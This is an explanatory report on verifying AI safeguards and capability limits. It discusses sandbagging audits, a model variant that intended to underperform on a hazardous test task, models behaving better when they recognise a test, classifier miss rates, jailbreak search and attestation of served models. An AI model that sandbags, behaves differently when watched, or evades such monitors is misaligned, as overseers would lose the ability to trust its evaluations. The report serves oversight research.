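Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, which gives an error of 2 bits per question, and training lowers the error to 0.5. The information it absorbs is the sum of how far its error is above 0.5 before each example. If the error falls to 0.6 after one example and 0.5 after two, the model has absorbed 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 bits. If the error instead falls by 0.1 with each example, it absorbs 12 bits. The faster improvement looks like elicitation of an ability the model already had, and the slower one looks like teaching.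 According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the ability is already there.

This distinction matters for judging whether unlearning removed anything, but the ceiling fails in either case for an attacker who can afford the training.

### When the model holds back

Sandbagging would make capability tests unreliable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team at UK AISI prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless they received a password. A blue team then had to identify those two.

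With 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and misclassified all three honest models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of a test task restored full performance on that task in both sandbagging models. It also raised some honest models' scores, so an improvement did not prove deception. That ambiguity is acceptable when testing a ceiling, because the aim is to find the highest score a model can reach, regardless of why it scored lower before.

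However, the demonstration had to come from the right task. One of the models underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other subjects did not restore its performance on them. The blue team judged it honest. Testers therefore need at least one good demonstration for each dangerous ability, which may be impossible to write for an open-ended research task. They should also treat the success with caution, because both models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B with an artificial lock.

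Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Mythos 5 by having an earlier model, Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities: 240 on AI research, 500 on cybersecurity and 1,700 on biology. The biology tests used a "helpful-only" variant, trained not to refuse. A researcher read the nine transcripts that the grader scored as suspicious. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then did the task. In two, it expressed an intention not to try too hard at one hazardous part. In the last, the model declined to cheat on a speed benchmark.

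Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging, but that the helpful-only variant's hesitation added some uncertainty to the biology results. It thought a significant effect was unlikely, partly because the hesitation did not seem to make the answers materially worse and several of its most important tests involved harmless tasks. None of the transcripts came from tests critical to its decisions about safeguards.

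The check is good evidence against sandbagging that a model reasons about openly. It is weaker evidence against a model imitating a less capable one without saying so, because reading transcripts failed to detect this in Taylor and colleagues' game. A stronger test would be to fine-tune Mythos 5 on a few expert demonstrations of each dangerous task and measure how much its score changes. Anthropic's later monitoring of Mythos 5.1 also found no instances of sandbagging, but monitoring has the same weakness.

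Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic suppressed activations linked to this recognition in Mythos 5. With one of the three vectors it tried, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more, though it still rarely helped with weapons. A refusal rate from an obvious test may therefore overstate how often the model would refuse in ordinary use.

Tools for uncovering sandbagging can also be misused. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that a bad actor could use its account of how sandbagging works to train models to sandbag in ways that resist auditing.

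### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose 300 independent attacks all fail. The true success rate *p* may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With *n* = 300, the bound is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts without a success. At $85 per attempt, the cost on The Last Ones, 300 attempts would come to $25,500 and 3,000 to $255,000.

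When some attacks succeed, the calculation gives a range of plausible miss rates. Fable 5's classifiers missed 3 of 410 episodes, or 0.73%. The 95% interval for the true miss rate is roughly 0.15% to 2.1%, and a rate outside it would make three misses an unusually high or low count. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts would have about a 7% chance of getting past the classifiers at least once at the low end of the interval and a 65% chance at the high end.

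Both calculations assume that future attempts resemble the tested ones. Suppose an attacker can word a request in 1,000 ways, and the classifier always blocks 999 of them and always misses one. Testers who try 300 wordings at random, with repeats allowed, have a 74% chance of never finding the exception. They would correctly report that the average miss rate is probably below 1%, but an attacker who finds the exception can use it every time. The interval describes the average over a fixed set of attempts, while a ceiling depends on the attacker's best attempt.

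Running more random trials is a poor way to search for that maximum. Skilled people who adapt to each failure do better, as AISI showed when it found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within hours. For cases where the deployment stays the same, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the testers' labour and skills with those the system's users could apply. The public bug bounty for Fable 5's safeguards drew roughly 1,000 hours of work, less than a team of ten working full-time would do in a month, so it provides some evidence of what amateurs can do but little of what an intelligence service could.

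### Is the tested system the one in use?

After a test, a provider could switch off a classifier, change a threshold or serve a compressed copy of the model, either deliberately or by accident. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' output for weeks before the company noticed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-team tests can't confirm that the model being served is the expected version.

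**Hardware attestation.** Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't alter or read. When the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. For each answer, the program computes a hash of the request and the answer, and the hardware signs both hashes together with a key that the operator cannot use. Anyone who knows the approved program's hash can check that that program produced the answer.

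Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safeguard. The check caught every simulated attempt to change the safeguard, the answer or the signature. Running in the sealed area made responses and safety checks 25% to 38% slower. One of the safeguards, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in the tests, and the signature would still have been valid when it missed something.

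The safeguard's code also has to be public for users to check it, which lets attackers study it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. An auditor tests a private model inside the sealed area, and the result goes into a public log with the signed fingerprint. Users can then confirm they are using the audited model without seeing its weights. The same approach could also work for a private classifier.

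The hardware has improved quickly. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that attestation on AI chips needed more research before regulators could rely on it, partly because it did not work across several chips at once. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that did. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the slowdown is under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Users still have to trust the chip maker, and a signed answer proves nothing about answers the provider generated on other machines.

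A provider can keep a signed log of the model version, classifier decision and token count for every request, with each entry including a hash of the one before. If it publishes the latest hash every hour, it can't rewrite an earlier entry without changing every hash that follows, so they would no longer match the published ones. The provider could still record false information, so an auditor has to check randomly chosen entries.

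The 3/*n* rule works much better here than it does for jailbreaks, because the provider has committed to the log before the auditor picks the sample. If 1% of entries are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Fable 5's withdrawn hidden limits affected only about 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor would have needed about 10,000 checks for the same chance of finding an affected entry.

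An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can rerun a logged request and compare the new answer with the logged one. Exact comparison fails because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the calculations, which can change with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even with random sampling turned off.

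Their method allows for small differences. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. Many systems then add random noise *g*ᵢ, scaled by a temperature *T*, and choose the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

If the provider and auditor use the same random seed, they get the same noise. Suppose the auditor's totals for two tokens are 2.11 and 2.10. Rounding could easily have led the provider to choose the token with the lower total. If the totals are 2.40 and 2.10, that choice is much more suspicious. Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs, and 300 tokens were enough for almost perfect detection of a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and auditor used different hardware. Work on repeatable inference, such as *LLM-42* (2026), could make the comparison easier.

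Recomputation can also help protect the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses it to look for stolen data hidden in a model's answers, since a thief can hide data only in tokens that differ from the expected ones.

The auditor needs the weights, so they have to check a closed model on the provider's premises or in sealed hardware. To check Fable 5, the auditor would also have to rerun the classifiers and confirm that flagged requests went to the right fallback model. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that a calculation is correct without sharing the weights, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

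Outside assessors need access to a company's staff and internal systems to find out who is allowed to switch off a classifier, which customers have exemptions and whether anybody reads the alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, argues that such access allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on internal practices. The public then has to trust the assessor, so it matters who pays them and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

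### Who gets the unrestricted version?

The June export directive showed that a provider may not even know its users' nationality. Vetted access requires the provider to know who its users are and keep track of them after approval.

A provider can check a passport or a company registration when somebody applies. After that, it usually sees an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. If 200 engineers at an approved company share one key, the provider has verified the company but doesn't know who sent a given request, which may have come from a former employee who still has a copy of the key.

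Personal logins tied to a physical security key are harder to share, and credentials that expire after a few hours limit the damage from theft. Approving people for a stated project lets reviewers compare each person's requests with that project. None of these measures stops an approved person from passing on the answers.

If each of a programme's 2,000 approved accounts has a 0.1% chance of theft or misuse in a year, the chance of at least one case is about 86%. Providers should therefore assume that an approved account will eventually be stolen or misused, and keep their most important limits on for approved users too. Anthropic's tiers partly do this by lifting only some of the blocking classifiers.

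Shared accounts are hard to identify from traffic alone. Logins from two countries within an hour may indicate a stolen password, or a company that routes its traffic through a foreign office. A sudden change in the kind of work is a better reason for a human to review the account. If the provider suspends accounts automatically, it may lock out a hospital's security team during an attack.

Testers can check the vetting process by submitting false applications with the provider's consent. If they submit 60 and all are rejected, then by the 3/*n* rule the pass rate for applications of that kind is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. But a real impostor will look for a kind that passes, as attackers do with jailbreaks. A useful test would therefore give skilled people several weeks to get approved, and would include separate attempts to buy access from resellers.

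### What an outsider would need to see

| Method | To believe that the limit holds | To believe that it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with fallback | Attacks by skilled outsiders who had time to adapt, and the fallback model's own scores | Attestation or an assessor's confirmation that all traffic passes the classifiers, with a notice for each fallback |
| Tool permissions | Every tool, credential and indirect network route, and a test in which the attacker controls the model | Logs of what actually left the system, stored where the agent can't change them |
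| Compute budgets | The current model's success rate at the cap, including repeated and resumed attempts | Signed token counts, and evidence that one person can't easily open many accounts |
| Activation steering | Scores across many retries and question formats, including attempts to evade the detector | Recomputed answers with the vector applied, and disclosure of when it applies |
| Reduced-rank inference | Scores at the exact rank in use, including hard tasks split into easy ones | A signed record of the rank for each request and of the rules for raising it |
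| Unlearning | Fine-tuning attacks by outsiders, and tests with held-out facts | A fingerprint showing that the tested weights are the ones served or published |
| Monitoring after fine-tuning or continual learning | Detection rates on planted harmful changes, and fresh tests of the agent's best performance | A complete log of tuned models, memory and tools, with the date of each one's last test |
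| Elicitation tests | The methods, budgets and demonstrations used, and how much of a known hidden ability they recovered | The same configuration fingerprint in the test report and in the live service |
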